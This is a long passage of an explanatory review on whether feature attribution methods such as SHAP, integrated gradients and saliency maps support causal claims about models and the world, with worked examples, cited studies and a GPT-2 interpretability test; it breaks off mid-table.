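# Whether feature attribution methods support causal conclusions

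## What does an attribution measure, and what does a causal claim add?

Feature attribution methods explain a predictive model by giving each input a number for its contribution to a particular output, or to the accuracy of the model's outputs in general. For example, a model might use a borrower's income, age and repayment record to predict the probability of default, and an attribution method would give a number to each of those three inputs. People want these numbers because many accurate models, such as neural networks and large ensembles of decision trees, have no formula short enough for a person to read. The best-known attributions are Shapley values, which come from game theory. Most people meet them through SHAP, a method and software package that Lundberg and Lee published in 2017.

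Medical researchers now use attributions to rank risk factors, and business researchers use them to explain why customers leave. Their readers usually care about the disease or the customers, not the model, and a ranked list of inputs looks much like a ranked list of causes. Whether it is one depends first on what the attributions measure.

### The Shapley value

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley asked how the members of a group should divide a payoff that they had earned together. In the application to models, the inputs are the members of the group. A coalition is a set of inputs that count as present while the rest count as dropped, and a value function v gives every coalition a number. With d inputs in all, forming the set N, the Shapley value of input i is

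φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every coalition S that leaves i out. The second bracket is the amount that i adds when it joins S. The first is a weight with a simple meaning. If the inputs arrive one at a time in random order, it is the probability that exactly the members of S arrive before i. A Shapley value is therefore the average amount that an input adds on arrival.

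Suppose a model uses two inputs, A and B, to predict whether a customer will renew a subscription. Its output is 0.2 with neither input, 0.5 with A alone, 0.3 with B alone and 0.8 with both. A raises the output by 0.3 if it is added first and by 0.5 if it is added after B, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.4. B raises the output by 0.1 or 0.3, so its Shapley value is 0.2. The two values sum to 0.6, the difference between the output with both inputs and the output with neither. On their own, A and B add only 0.3 and 0.1, so the other 0.2 comes from their combination, and the Shapley formula divides it equally between them.

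*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a taxonomy of attribution methods, lists the four conditions that lead to this formula. The values must sum to the total. An input that never changes a coalition's value must get zero. Two inputs that add the same amount to every coalition must get equal values. The values for a weighted sum of two value functions must equal the same weighted sum of each function's values. Shapley proved that exactly one rule meets all four conditions. However, the proof takes the value function as given. It does not cover how the numbers 0.2, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.8 were obtained, which is most of the difficulty for a predictive model.

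The number of coalitions doubles with each added input and passes a million at twenty inputs, so most software uses a sample of them. Models built from decision trees are an exception because their structure allows an exact calculation in reasonable time.

### What to divide, and how to drop an input

A Shapley value divides a chosen quantity among a model's inputs. This is usually the prediction for a single case, as in the example above, but it can also be the model's accuracy. SAGE, a loss-based attribution method, defines a coalition's value as the negative of the model's average error with only those inputs, so an input earns credit for the error it removes. Attributing a prediction, by contrast, requires no information about the actual outcome. If a model is trained on shuffled outcomes, its predictions can still be divided among its inputs, but on fresh data there would be almost no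 accuracy for a loss-based attribution to divide. The familiar SHAP ranking averages the absolute attributions of predictions over many cases, so it summarises predictions rather than accuracy.

The other decision is what to put in place of the dropped inputs, since a model that expects eight numbers usually won't run on five. Suppose a customer uses a product every day and the company spends a lot on advertising to them. We then drop the usage input and keep ad spend.

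A baseline value function replaces usage with one fixed reference value, such as zero or the average. A marginal value function draws usage values from all customers, regardless of ad spend, and averages the model's outputs: v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)], where x_S stands for the values that stay in. A conditional value function draws usage values only from customers with similar ad spend, most of whom are heavy users: v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]. The marginal and conditional versions agree when the features are independent. Real features seldom are, and then the two versions give different Shapley values for the same model and customer. Since SHAP appeared, researchers have disagreed about which way of dropping inputs is right.

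The choice of baseline alone can shift all the credit to one input. Sarpong and Commey give the example of a model that multiplies two inputs, x₁ × x₂, at the point where both equal 1. Against a baseline of (0, 0), each input gets half the credit. Against a baseline of (1, 0), the second input gets all of it, since only that input differs from its baseline value. Both attributions are correct for their baselines, but a reader who does not know the baseline cannot tell which comparison was made.

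### Gradients and leave-one-out

Not every attribution averages over coalitions. A saliency map uses the derivative of the output with respect to each input, often its absolute value, at the case in question. It measures how steeply the output responds to a tiny change, and for an image model the result is a picture of the sensitive pixels. Integrated gradients accumulate the same derivative along a straight line from a baseline x′ to the actual input x:

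IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Like Shapley values, integrated gradients sum to f(x) − f(x′). They can differ sharply from a saliency map where the output has levelled off. For example, the function 1 − e^(−5x) rises by 0.993 between x = 0 and x = 1, but its slope at x = 1 is only 0.034. A saliency map would show the input as almost irrelevant at that point, while integrated gradients with a baseline of zero would attribute the full 0.993 to it.

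Leave-one-out importance is the change in a model's output when one input is removed and the others are kept. In the two-input example, removing A from the full set lowers the output by 0.5, and removing B lowers it by 0.3. These sum to 0.8, although the output rose by only 0.6, because the extra output that A and B produce only in combination is counted twice. In another version, the analyst retrains the model without the feature and compares the errors, which measures how useful the feature is for prediction instead of how one fixed model behaves.

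### Seeing and setting

A causal claim concerns what would happen if someone changed something. Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues illustrate the difference with a simulated company that wants to know which subscribers will renew (*Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, an article in the SHAP package's documentation). They wrote the code that generates the 10,000 customers, so they know every causal relationship in the data. A causal graph shows such relationships with an arrow from each variable to every variable it directly influences.

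In this graph, a customer's need for the product influences renewal. It also influences the discount, because sales staff offer larger discounts to customers who seem lukewarm. Product need is therefore a confounder, a common cause of a feature and the outcome. The following example uses round numbers, not those of the simulation. Suppose half the customers need the product, and 20% of them get a discount, compared with 80% of the others. Among customers who need the product, 85% renew with a discount and 80% without. Among the others, 35% renew with a discount and 30% without. The discount raises the renewal rate by five percentage points in both groups. Yet only 45% of all customers with a discount renew, compared with 70% of those without one, because most discounts went to customers who were less likely to renew anyway.

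The notation do(X = x) marks the difference. It stands for an intervention: someone sets X to the value x from outside, which cuts X off from its usual causes. Written out for the discount, with the sums running over the two levels of need:

Seeing: P(renew | discount) = Σ P(renew | discount, need) × P(need | discount)

Setting: P(renew | do(discount)) = Σ P(renew | discount, need) × P(need)

Only the last factor changes. Seeing that a customer got a discount tells us something about that customer's need, whereas giving everyone a discount leaves the mix of needs as it was. If every customer gets a discount, 60% renew, compared with 55% if nobody does. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) derives the general form of this contrast for a feature that shares a hidden common cause with other influences on the outcome. In Dillon and colleagues'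 simulation, too, the trained model associated larger discounts with fewer renewals, although the true effect was small and positive.

Sales calls have a different structure. Each call counts as an interaction with the customer, and interactions encourage renewal, so interactions are a mediator, a variable through which a cause acts on the outcome. The effects can be calculated exactly from the simulation's code. One extra call adds 0.005 to the renewal score by itself, 0.015 through interactions, and 0.018 by slightly raising the customer's need for the product. The total effect, which is the call's effect through all routes, is about 0.038 if we ignore a few tiny ones. The direct effect is the part that does not pass through other listed variables, so it depends on which variables are listed. It is 0.005 if both interactions and product need are listed. The company cannot measure product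 need, though, and if only interactions are listed, the direct effect is about 0.023. "The effect of sales calls" can therefore correctly refer to any of these three numbers.

Ad spend is a collider, a variable with two causes. The company spends more on heavy users and on customers who come up for renewal soon after a product upgrade. Usage and upgrade timing are unrelated across the customer base. But among customers with the same moderate ad spend, those without a recent upgrade must be heavy users, and those with one must be light users. Looking only at cases with the same value of a collider creates an association between its causes.

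Two variables are conditionally independent given a third if someone who already knows the third learns nothing about one of them from the other. *cc-Shapley* (Martin and Haufe, 2026) restates the standard rule for reading such independence off a graph. A path between two variables transmits no association if it runs through a known variable that is not a collider on that path, or through a collider that is unknown along with everything downstream of it. If no path transmits association, the two variables are independent given the known variables. Every path from ad spend to renewal starts by going back to usage or to the last upgrade, so for someone who knows those two, ad spend adds no information about who will renew.

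### Three claims about one feature

Saying that ad spend "matters" for renewal could mean at least three things, and evidence for one need not support the others. *Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) separates such meanings by defining when a feature is irrelevant in each sense. Three of its definitions correspond to the claims people most often confuse.

| Claim | It is false when | A check requires |
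|---|---|---|
| The input changes the model's output | the output stays the same whatever value the input takes, with the other inputs fixed | the model |
| The feature helps to predict the outcome | the lowest error that a class of models can reach is the same without the feature | data on outcomes, a class of models and a measure of error |
| The feature causes the outcome | the outcome has the same distribution whatever value someone sets the feature to | an experiment, or data together with assumptions about what causes what |

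The result for the simulated company's ad spend differs from row to row. Ad spend clearly changes the model's output, as it was among the top three features in the SHAP ranking that Dillon and colleagues computed. It predicts renewal well on its own, but adds nothing for a good enough model that already has usage and the date of the last upgrade. The trained model relied on it anyway, because the training procedure favours simple models and ad spend combines information from two useful features. Ad spend has no effect on renewal, since its coefficient in the simulation code is zero.

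Bug reports are a different case because they help predict renewal without causing it. Customers who need the product report more bugs and also renew more often, so bug reports are a proxy for product need. The company cannot measure need directly, so no other feature fully replaces them. Filing extra reports would not lead more customers to renew. Product need is a strong cause of renewal, but it receives no attribution because it is not among the model's inputs.

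Part of the confusion comes from using one name for both a feature of an object in the world and the number entered into the algorithm. Janzing and colleagues distinguish the two, which are ordinarily equal. But someone can enter a different ad spend into the model without changing the real budget, and the output will change because a program's inputs cause its outputs. Many authors call the marginal value function "interventional" for this reason. This intervention acts only on the model's input, so knowing its result requires no knowledge of what causes what among customers.

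Which claim someone needs depends on the task. A finance department can forecast revenue from ad spend and bug reports, provided next year's customers behave like this year's. Dillon and colleagues call this a prediction task. A team deciding where to spend money has a causal task, and the same model can mislead them.

### How published papers slide from one claim to another

Sarpong and Commey list three misreadings that they say have all appeared in applied papers, though they name none of the papers. One is that a feature caused the model's positive prediction. Suppose the company with inputs A and B treats any output above 0.4 as a likely renewal. B has an attribution of 0.2, but without B the output would be 0.5, which still counts as a likely renewal. B contributed to the score but wasn't necessary for the result. Sarpong and Commey say that none of the three claims is safe without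 strong assumptions about the process that generated the data. That seems too strict for this one. A claim about the model's output requires the model, a stated reference and a careful definition of "caused", but no assumptions about how customers behave.

In a linear model with a marginal value function, a feature's attribution is its coefficient times the difference between its value and its average. If the coefficient is 2 and the value is three units above average, the attribution is 6, but raising the feature by one more unit changes the prediction by 2. Reading the attribution as the effect of a one-unit increase is therefore another mistake. Because this mistake is about the model's own behavior, the model's owner can detect it by changing the input and running the model again.

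The last item on the list is that one feature is more important than another for the underlying phenomenon. This is a claim about the world, so rerunning the model can't settle it. In the subscription example, this reading would rank ad spend above sales calls, even though only sales calls, of the two, influence renewal.

*From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (Ragodos, Wang and colleagues, 2024) provides evidence of how often this happens. It audits 150 papers from the business literature since 2018 that applied SHAP or LIME (a method that fits a simple linear model around a single prediction). In 42% of them, the authors clearly used the explanations to draw conclusions about the data, and another 15% were ambiguous. Top journals published 76% of the papers that clearly did this, about the same as their share of the whole collection (109 of 150). The audit counted any inference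 about how the outcome varies with a feature in the data, which may be purely descriptive, so the 42% is not a count of causal claims. But some of the wording it recorded is causal. One paper inferred from the three highest SHAP values that increasing those features would raise the outcome, and another urged policy makers to increase the features with high SHAP importance.

Medical authors often acknowledge this problem. A 2026 fertility study, *Development and validation of interpretable machine learning models*, warns that high SHAP importance is not evidence that changing a variable would change the chance of a live birth. *Non-invasive opportunistic screening for diabetes mellitus*, from the same year, simulates changes to diet and sleep and correctly limits its claim to the model's output, describing the results as modifications of the model's inputs, not as biological effects.

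The caveat that attributions are not causal is harder to keep when someone has to act on them. *An AI-driven model for risk stratification and prototype intervention mapping*, a study of dementia risk, states that its SHAP values concern prediction only and that gait speed should not be treated as a causal risk factor. Yet the SHAP ranking then feeds a module that matches modifiable features, including gait speed, to existing treatment guidelines. Those guidelines may well be based on trials, but in that case the trials justify the treatment and the ranking adds no support. *A generative AI multi-agent framework with integrated XAI governance for cancer diagnostics*, a review, warns that a feature with a high attribution may be a proxy for a confounder that nobody can change, in which case advice to change the feature is useless or even harmful.

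Some authors make the causal claim deliberately. *A model for understanding the causes and consequences of walking impairments*, from 2022, presents Shapley values as a method for "quantifying causal effects". Its authors describe their model as causal, unlike someone who runs SHAP on whatever columns are available. The causal content comes from the assumptions built into the model, and the Shapley formula only divides the model's output among the variables. They still caution that the values do not necessarily predict the result of treatment, because an operation may change several variables at once and patients compensate.

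As a remedy for unclear reporting, Sarpong and Commey propose a checklist of ten items:

1. the model and the output that the attribution explains
2. what counts as a feature
3. the baseline or reference distribution
4. the value function, or the way of perturbing inputs
5. the path or the sampling of coalitions
6. the mathematical conditions that the method meets
7. the approximation error
8. a check that the attributions change when the model's weights or the training labels are scrambled
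9. measures of faithfulness to the model and of stability
10. the known failure modes that apply

The list would make most attributions reproducible, which many now are not. It does much less for causal readings, which it covers only in the last item, as one of several failure modes. In the list's worked example, a credit-risk model, that item notes that income and the ratio of debt to income are correlated at 0.71. It does not address whether a borrower who paid off debt would become less likely to default, and the other nine items would not help answer that question. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) lists what any causal claim requires: stated assumptions about confounders, measurement and the class of models, together with an experiment or a natural experiment. Without these, the paper treats attributions as hints for forming hypotheses, and Ragodos and colleagues take the same position.

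## Does an attribution show what causes the model's output?

The easiest causal claim to support is that a particular input changes the model's output, which is a claim about the model alone. But researchers disagree about which Shapley values describe this kind of cause, and some common inferences from the values are invalid even when the values are calculated exactly.

### Setting a number in the program

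Janzing and colleagues use their distinction between real features and the numbers entered into a program to argue for the marginal value function. Take a coalition S of inputs and set them to their values in the case at hand. Because this is an intervention, the other inputs do not react. They keep their usual mix of values, including their correlations with one another. The expected output is then

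E[Y | do(X_S = x_S)] = E[f(x_S, X_rest)]

where Y is the model's output. The right-hand side is the marginal value function. A conditional value function would let the other inputs react, as though typing a higher ad spend into the program turned the customer into a heavier user.

Their main example is a model with two binary inputs that ignores one of them: f(x₁, x₂) = x₁. In the data, x₂ is always equal to x₁, and the values 0 and 1 are equally common. The two value functions differ for just one coalition:

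| Inputs kept | Conditional value | Marginal value |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| x₁ | x₁ | x₁ |
| x₂ | x₂, which equals x₁ | 1/2 |
| both | x₁ | x₁ |

Each input is added first in half of the orderings. With the conditional function, adding x₂ changes the value by x₁ − 1/2 if it is added first and by nothing if it is added second, so its Shapley value is x₁/2 − 1/4. This is +1/4 when both inputs are 1 and −1/4 when both are 0, and x₁ has the same Shapley value. With the marginal function, x₂ has a Shapley value of zero, and x₁ has the whole difference from the average output, which is plus or minus 1/2.

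This is consistent with the condition that an input that never changes a coalition's value must get zero. The condition applies to the values in the table, regardless of whether the program ever reads x₂. In the conditional column, x₂ changes one of those values because anyone who knows x₂ also knows x₁.

The correlation does not have to be perfect. Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, works out the conditional values for a linear model whose two inputs have mean 0, variance 1 and correlation ρ:

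φ₁ = β₁x₁ + (ρ/2)(β₂x₁ − β₁x₂)

If the model ignores x₁, so that β₁ = 0, the conditional value of x₁ is ρβ₂x₁/2. With a correlation of 0.6, a coefficient of 2 on the other input and x₁ one standard deviation above average, this equals 0.6. This also happens with real data. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) trained a linear model on an American health survey to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. They left body mass index out of the model, but the conditional values still gave it some of the credit because it correlates with features the model uses.

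Rozenfeld also shows that, for two inputs, the conditional Shapley values are the average of two sets of causal ones, one assuming that x₁ causes x₂ and the other that x₂ causes x₁. Rozenfeld therefore argues that the conditional approach infers causation from correlation, and rejects it entirely for correlated features. The criticism is fair if someone reads the values as effects of setting inputs, but it doesn't apply if they only want to know how much each feature reveals about the prediction.

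Janzing and colleagues add numerical tests on linear models, in which the marginal values come much closer than the conditional ones to the correct attribution. But they calculate the correct attribution with the formula for the marginal Shapley value in a linear model, so the tests could not have favoured the conditional values. The case for marginal values therefore rests on the argument from interventions.

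### Inputs that never occur

The main objection to marginal draws is that they combine values that never occur together. Rozenfeld, who defends marginal draws, gives the example of a driving licence held by someone under 16. The copied-feature example has the same problem because its draws include x₁ = 1 with x₂ = 0.

Nothing in training ensures that a model behaves sensibly on such inputs. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) describes a hypothetical image classifier that tends to output "dog" when an image contains many random black pixels. If the attribution method replaces dropped pixels with black ones, its attributions for a real photograph of a dog may largely reflect this quirk.

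Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, compared marginal and conditional Shapley values in a case with a known right answer. They generated 10,000 data points with 20 features each. In 99% of the points, every feature was a noisy copy of the same hidden 0 or 1. In the other 1%, the outliers, the first five features were noisy copies of the opposite value. A detector identified the outliers with perfect accuracy, so the five largest attributions for an outlier should go to those five features. The marginal values failed this test for a quarter of the outliers when there was little noise and for two-thirds at the highest noise level. The conditional values made far fewer errors. The marginal draws had mixed features from different points, which created new outliers that the detector also responded to.

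The marginal values in this experiment describe how the detector behaves on mixtures that nobody will ever submit to it. Explaining why this point looks odd among real points requires a different average.

Frye and colleagues also trained a network on census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. They then adjusted a copy so that it no longer depended on the input for sex. The two networks made the same prediction for 98.5% of people. Sex had a marginal attribution of zero in the copy, because changing that input no longer affected the predictions. Its conditional attributions were similar in both networks, because the copy's predictions still followed sex about as closely as before, presumably through correlated inputs. An auditor looking for discrimination would want to know about this remaining association at least as much as about the lack of a direct effect.

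For a very good model, conditional values reflect the data more than the program. As the model's predicted probabilities approach the true ones, the conditional value of a coalition approaches p(y | x_S), the probability of the outcome given the kept features. To check this, Frye and colleagues trained a random forest to predict LSD use from ten yes-or-no answers about other drugs. They also trained a separate forest on each of the 1,024 subsets of these answers and calculated how much accuracy each answer added on average. These gains agreed with the conditional Shapley values of the original forest. So if a model is good, its conditional values can support the claim that a feature helps predict the outcome.

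Chen and colleagues conclude that the choice depends on the application, and give an example for each side. In the first, a logistic regression predicts which borrowers will default. For each loan applicant, they ranked the inputs by Shapley value and replaced up to ten of them, in that order, with their averages. The predicted risk fell much further with the marginal ranking. This was almost guaranteed, because setting one input of a linear model to its average removes exactly that input's marginal Shapley value. The result also applies only to the lender's score, since changing a number on a form does not make the applicant more likely to repay.

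In their other example, Chen and colleagues took real measurements of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response as the sum of 40 of these genes plus noise. They then fitted a lasso, a linear model that tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and ignore the others. Ranking the genes by conditional values recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by marginal values, because conditional values gave credit to genes that the lasso had ignored. Marginal values did about as well when the lasso was replaced with an elastic net, which spreads its coefficients over correlated genes. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, while the conditional calculation took six hours. So even someone studying the genes rather than the model could use marginal values with a better-chosen model. The simulation doesn't show whether spreading credit over correlated genes would find real causes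 elsewhere.

*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still describes the choice between marginal and conditional Shapley values as a source of controversy, but much of the disagreement disappears once it is clear what the values are meant to show. If the calculation is exact, a non-zero marginal value proves that the output depends on that input somewhere, though perhaps only at combinations that never occur. A non-zero conditional value shows only that the feature carries information about the output, by itself or together with others, and the output may not depend on it at all. Janzing and colleagues therefore have the better argument when the claim is that an input changes the model's output. Impossible inputs can make a marginal value useless in practice, but the conditional value still doesn't measure the input's effect on the output.

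### What the value leaves open about a changed input

Suppose a bank uses marginal values and tells an applicant that income contributed +0.2 to the approval score. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that, in general, this attribution is not enough to determine whether a slightly higher income would raise the score.

The theorem applies to every attribution method that is complete and linear. Complete means that the attributions sum to the difference between the model's output and its average output over a baseline distribution. Linear here means that when a model is a sum of functions, one for each input, each input gets the attribution it would get from its own function alone. SHAP and integrated gradients meet both conditions.

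The theorem also needs two assumptions. The first is that the input can vary continuously around its present value and the baseline includes values outside the range of changes in question. If the baseline is the training data, a single example outside the range can be enough. The second is that the model could come from a class rich enough to combine any behaviour inside the range with a piecewise linear function outside it. Neural networks of moderate size satisfy this.

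Under these assumptions, any attribution is compatible with any model behaviour near the present input. Suppose a model's score depends only on income, the applicant earns 40,000, and the baseline is 10,000. If the score is 0.6 at 40,000 and 0.4 at 10,000, completeness requires an attribution of 0.2. But the score could be rising, falling or flat around 40,000. If it is falling, an applicant who earns slightly more gets a lower score despite the positive attribution. If the score at 10,000 were also 0.6, the attribution would be zero, however steeply the score changed around 40,000. Linearity extends the argument to models with many inputs, because such a model may depend on only one of them.

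Bilodeau and colleagues state the result in terms of a statistical test. The user sees only the attribution and has to decide, for example, whether the output rises or falls when the input increases. Specificity is the probability of accepting "rises" when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability of rejecting it when "falls" is true, each taken for the least favourable model. The theorem says that

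specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

which is no better than tossing a coin. Two familiar inferences are therefore invalid without further assumptions: that increasing an input with a positive attribution will increase the output, and that an input with zero attribution can change without affecting the output.

A marginal Shapley value averages the results of many interventions. Most of them also replace other inputs and compare the case with distant ones. The average is causal, which is consistent with Janzing and colleagues, but it doesn't show the result of one small change to one input.

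The theorem concerns the least favourable model, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested models trained on real data, using eight standard datasets, five of tables and three of images. They trained ten networks on each dataset, moved one input at a time by up to 10% of its range in either direction, and recorded how the output responded. In almost all the experiments, SHAP and integrated gradients were hardly better than chance at predicting the direction of the response or whether it was unusually strong. Plain gradients and LIME did much better than chance on some of the tables, but no method did on the images.

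The theorem has exceptions. In a linear model, dividing an input's marginal attribution by the input's distance from its average gives its coefficient, which determines the effect of any change to that input. In a smooth model, the gradient by definition shows how the output responds to a small enough change in the inputs. For other cases, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend repeatedly changing the input and running the model. One of their examples tests whether changing ten inputs by 5% can move the output by more than 1%. If the output cannot change faster than the inputs, about 20,000 runs detect such a response with a probability of over 90% and never report one that doesn't exist. That many runs is practical for most models, but the number needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs that change together.

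### Removing the top-ranked inputs

Changing inputs is also the usual way to test attributions. In a deletion test, researchers remove inputs one at a time, highest attribution first, and record how fast the output falls. In an insertion test, they start with all the inputs removed and restore them in the same order. For images, the removed pixels become black, blurred or noisy.

In the subscription example with inputs A and B, deleting A first gives outputs of 0.8, 0.3 and 0.2, which average 0.43. Deleting B first gives 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2, which average 0.5. A lower average is better in a deletion test and a higher one is better in an insertion test, so the attribution that ranks A above B does better in both. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) follows the common practice of subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score. These scores depend only on the order of the inputs,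 so they cannot show whether an attribution of 0.4 is the right size.

Attributions often pass a basic version of the test. *How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?* (2026) ran it on forecasts for 30 sales series. Deleting data points in order of their SHAP values damaged the forecasts much faster than deleting them in random order, and inserting them in SHAP order restored the forecasts much faster. Both differences were statistically significant with all five random seeds. The ranking therefore contains information about what changes the output, although random order is a low standard. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) runs this kind of test on language models, removing 5% of a text's tokens at a time and measuring how often the predicted class changes.

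It is harder to tell which of two good attribution methods is better, because the answer depends on what replaces the deleted inputs. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) ran deletion tests on more than 15 attribution methods for an image classifier, using replacements including black, the average colour, noise and shuffled pixels. The ranking of the methods changed considerably with the replacement. They prove that this happens even in a linear model, where integrated gradients and a few other methods achieve the best possible deletion score if deleted pixels are set to zero, but saliency maps are optimal if deletion adds uniform noise to the pixels.

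Insertion scores gave a more stable ranking because of a flaw in the test. About 80% of the score came from steps at which the image was still very unlike anything in the training data. At those steps, the highest-scoring method is the one that gets the classifier back to familiar images fastest. None of the usual replacements removed information thoroughly without also creating strange images, so the dispute about marginal draws also applies to the test used to judge the attributions.

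*How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) describes two tests that try to account for a model's unfamiliarity with images that have pixels deleted. ROAR retrains the model on images without the top-ranked pixels, so that a drop in accuracy no longer reflects mere unfamiliarity. But the retrained model is a different one, so its accuracy shows whether the pixels were useful for prediction, not whether the original model relied on them. ROAD keeps the original model and fills the gaps with plausible values. It also corrects for the shape of the deleted area, which can itself reveal what was in the picture.

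Sarpong and Commey point out that people use "faithfulness" for several measures that are not equivalent. One of them only checks that the attributions sum to the change in output. SHAP and integrated gradients pass that check by construction, so passing it doesn't show whether they credit the right inputs.

Even an excellent insertion score shows only that some inputs are enough to cause an output, not how they caused it in the case being explained. Zhang and McMillan (2025), in *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, searched directly for pixel rankings that maximise the insertion score, and obtained higher scores than any existing attribution method. They then identified the internal channels that had supported the classifier's prediction for the original image, by switching channels off until the predicted probability fell by half. With those channels disabled, the optimised rankings still kept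 about 80% of their insertion score. The selected pixels could produce the prediction, but largely through parts of the network that the original prediction had not depended on.

### Scrambling the model

Another kind of test changes the model instead of the image. If an attribution describes what the model has learned, destroying what it has learned should change the attribution. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the trained weights of image classifiers with random ones, layer by layer from the output down. They also trained networks on randomly shuffled labels, which a large network can memorise but not use to classify new images.

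Plain gradients changed in both tests. Guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, produced almost the same picture however many layers Adebayo and colleagues had randomised. Its maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that involves no training. With integrated gradients, the signs of the attributions changed almost at once, but the outline of the object remained visible, so a person judging by eye could mistake a map from a randomised network for a real explanation.

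Later work weakened the case for using the randomisation test to choose between methods. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images that contained two objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation and plain gradients both passed the test on this task, and both highlighted the object that mattered. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022), Binder, Weber and colleagues found that guided backpropagation did better than plain gradients when they covered parts of the image and measured the model's response. They give two reasons why this result conflicts with the randomisation test. First, any map that changes a lot scores well on the test, and a map of random noise changes the most. Second, randomising the upper layers leaves the lower ones intact, so parts of the image that the lower layers filter out stay irrelevant,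 and a correct map should stay partly the same.

Passing the test therefore proves little about whether an attribution is right. A failure is more serious when the map looks the same even though the whole network is random, because such a map cannot show what the model learned in training.

### Inside a language model

Researchers can also intervene inside modern language models, between input and output. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, used such interventions to check attributions in GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters. They used a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite the activity of one layer as 32,768 internal features, few of which are active at once. They then trained small classifiers, called probes, to tell from these features whether a sentence from a film review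 was positive or negative. SHAP, integrated gradients and gradient × input divided each probe's output among the features.

The researchers measured actual effects by changing one internal feature at a time inside GPT-2. They either set the feature to zero (ablation) or added a fixed amount to it (steering), then recorded how much the change shifted the model's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word. The table gives rank correlations across 116 internal features for steering and a probe with one hidden layer. A value of 1 would mean identical rankings, and 0 would mean no relation.

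| Method | With the other two methods | With the size of the measured effect | With its direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.62 and 0.42 | 0.28 | −0.16 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.62 and 0.80 | 0.28 | −0.05 |
| Gradient × input | 0.80 and 0.42 | 0.20 | −0.03 |

The methods agreed with one another much more than with the measured effects, so agreement between methods is poor evidence that they have identified causes. With a linear probe, the three methods agree perfectly because their formulas become identical. The two correlations of 0.28 remained significant after a correction for the number of tests, but none of the correlations for direction did. When Xie and Al-Moubayed repeated the steering experiment with ten random samples of 20 features, none of the 150 tests was significant after a joint correction.

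The weak correlations are harder to interpret because the attributions explain a probe, while the measured effects come from GPT-2 itself. The SHAP values for the linear probe were exact, so they described that probe correctly regardless of how GPT-2 behaved. An internal feature can affect how a classifier labels a review without affecting which word GPT-2 would write next. The study is therefore better evidence against using a probe's attributions to explain a language model than against using SHAP to describe the probe.

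The study's averaging of attributions may also explain some of the lack of agreement on direction. For the linear probe, a feature's average signed attribution is its weight times the difference between its mean activity in 2,000 test sentences and in 100 reference sentences. Both samples come from the same dataset, so the difference is largely due to chance, and so is the attribution's sign. The probe's raw weights avoid this problem, and their correlation with the direction of the effects was 0.41. Attributions for individual sentences also avoid the averaging, but in a separate ablation test on 100 sentences, restricted to the features active in each, their average correlation with direction was only 0.14 for the linear probe and 0.09 for the other.

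Xie and Al-Moubayed also edited sentences so that they knew the cause of the change. In 100 cases they added a short clause such as "it was wonderful" to a neutral sentence. SHAP then did fairly well at telling apart the internal features whose activity had changed and randomly chosen ones, scoring 0.79, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In another 100 cases they deleted the only emotional word in a sentence, and SHAP scored 0.52. GPT-2's preference still moved in the expected direction after 77% of the deletions, so the edits had an effect that SHAP did not locate. The researchers' explanation is that deleting a word changes many internal features slightly, each by too little to stand out.

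## When does a non-zero attribution point to a cause in the world?

Whether a feature with a non-zero attribution causes the outcome in real patients or customers depends on facts that are in neither the model nor its training data. Two simple made-up examples show why.

### Two worlds with the same data

Both worlds have two features, X and M, and an outcome Y. All the noise terms are independent and normally distributed with mean zero.

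In world 1, the causal graph is X → M → Y. X has mean 0 and variance 1, M equals X plus noise with variance 1, and Y equals M plus noise with variance 1.

In world 2, M has mean 0 and variance 2. X equals half of M plus noise with variance 1/2, and Y equals M plus noise with variance 1. The graph is X ← M → Y.

In both worlds the variances of X, M and Y are 1, 2 and 3. The covariance is 1 between X and M, 1 between X and Y, and 2 between M and Y. Because the variables are normal with mean zero, these six numbers determine their joint distribution, so no amount of data on X, M and Y can distinguish the worlds. But setting X to 3 raises the average of Y from 0 to 3 in world 1 and leaves it at 0 in world 2.

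The best prediction of Y is M itself, so suppose the model is f = M. With the marginal value function, X gets an attribution of zero in both worlds because the model never uses it. That zero is correct about the model, but in world 1, where X is a cause of Y, it would mislead anyone looking for Y's causes.

Now score each coalition by how much of the variance of Y its best prediction explains:

| Features kept | Variance explained |
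|---|---|
| none | 0 |
| X | 1 |
| M | 2 |
| X and M | 2 |

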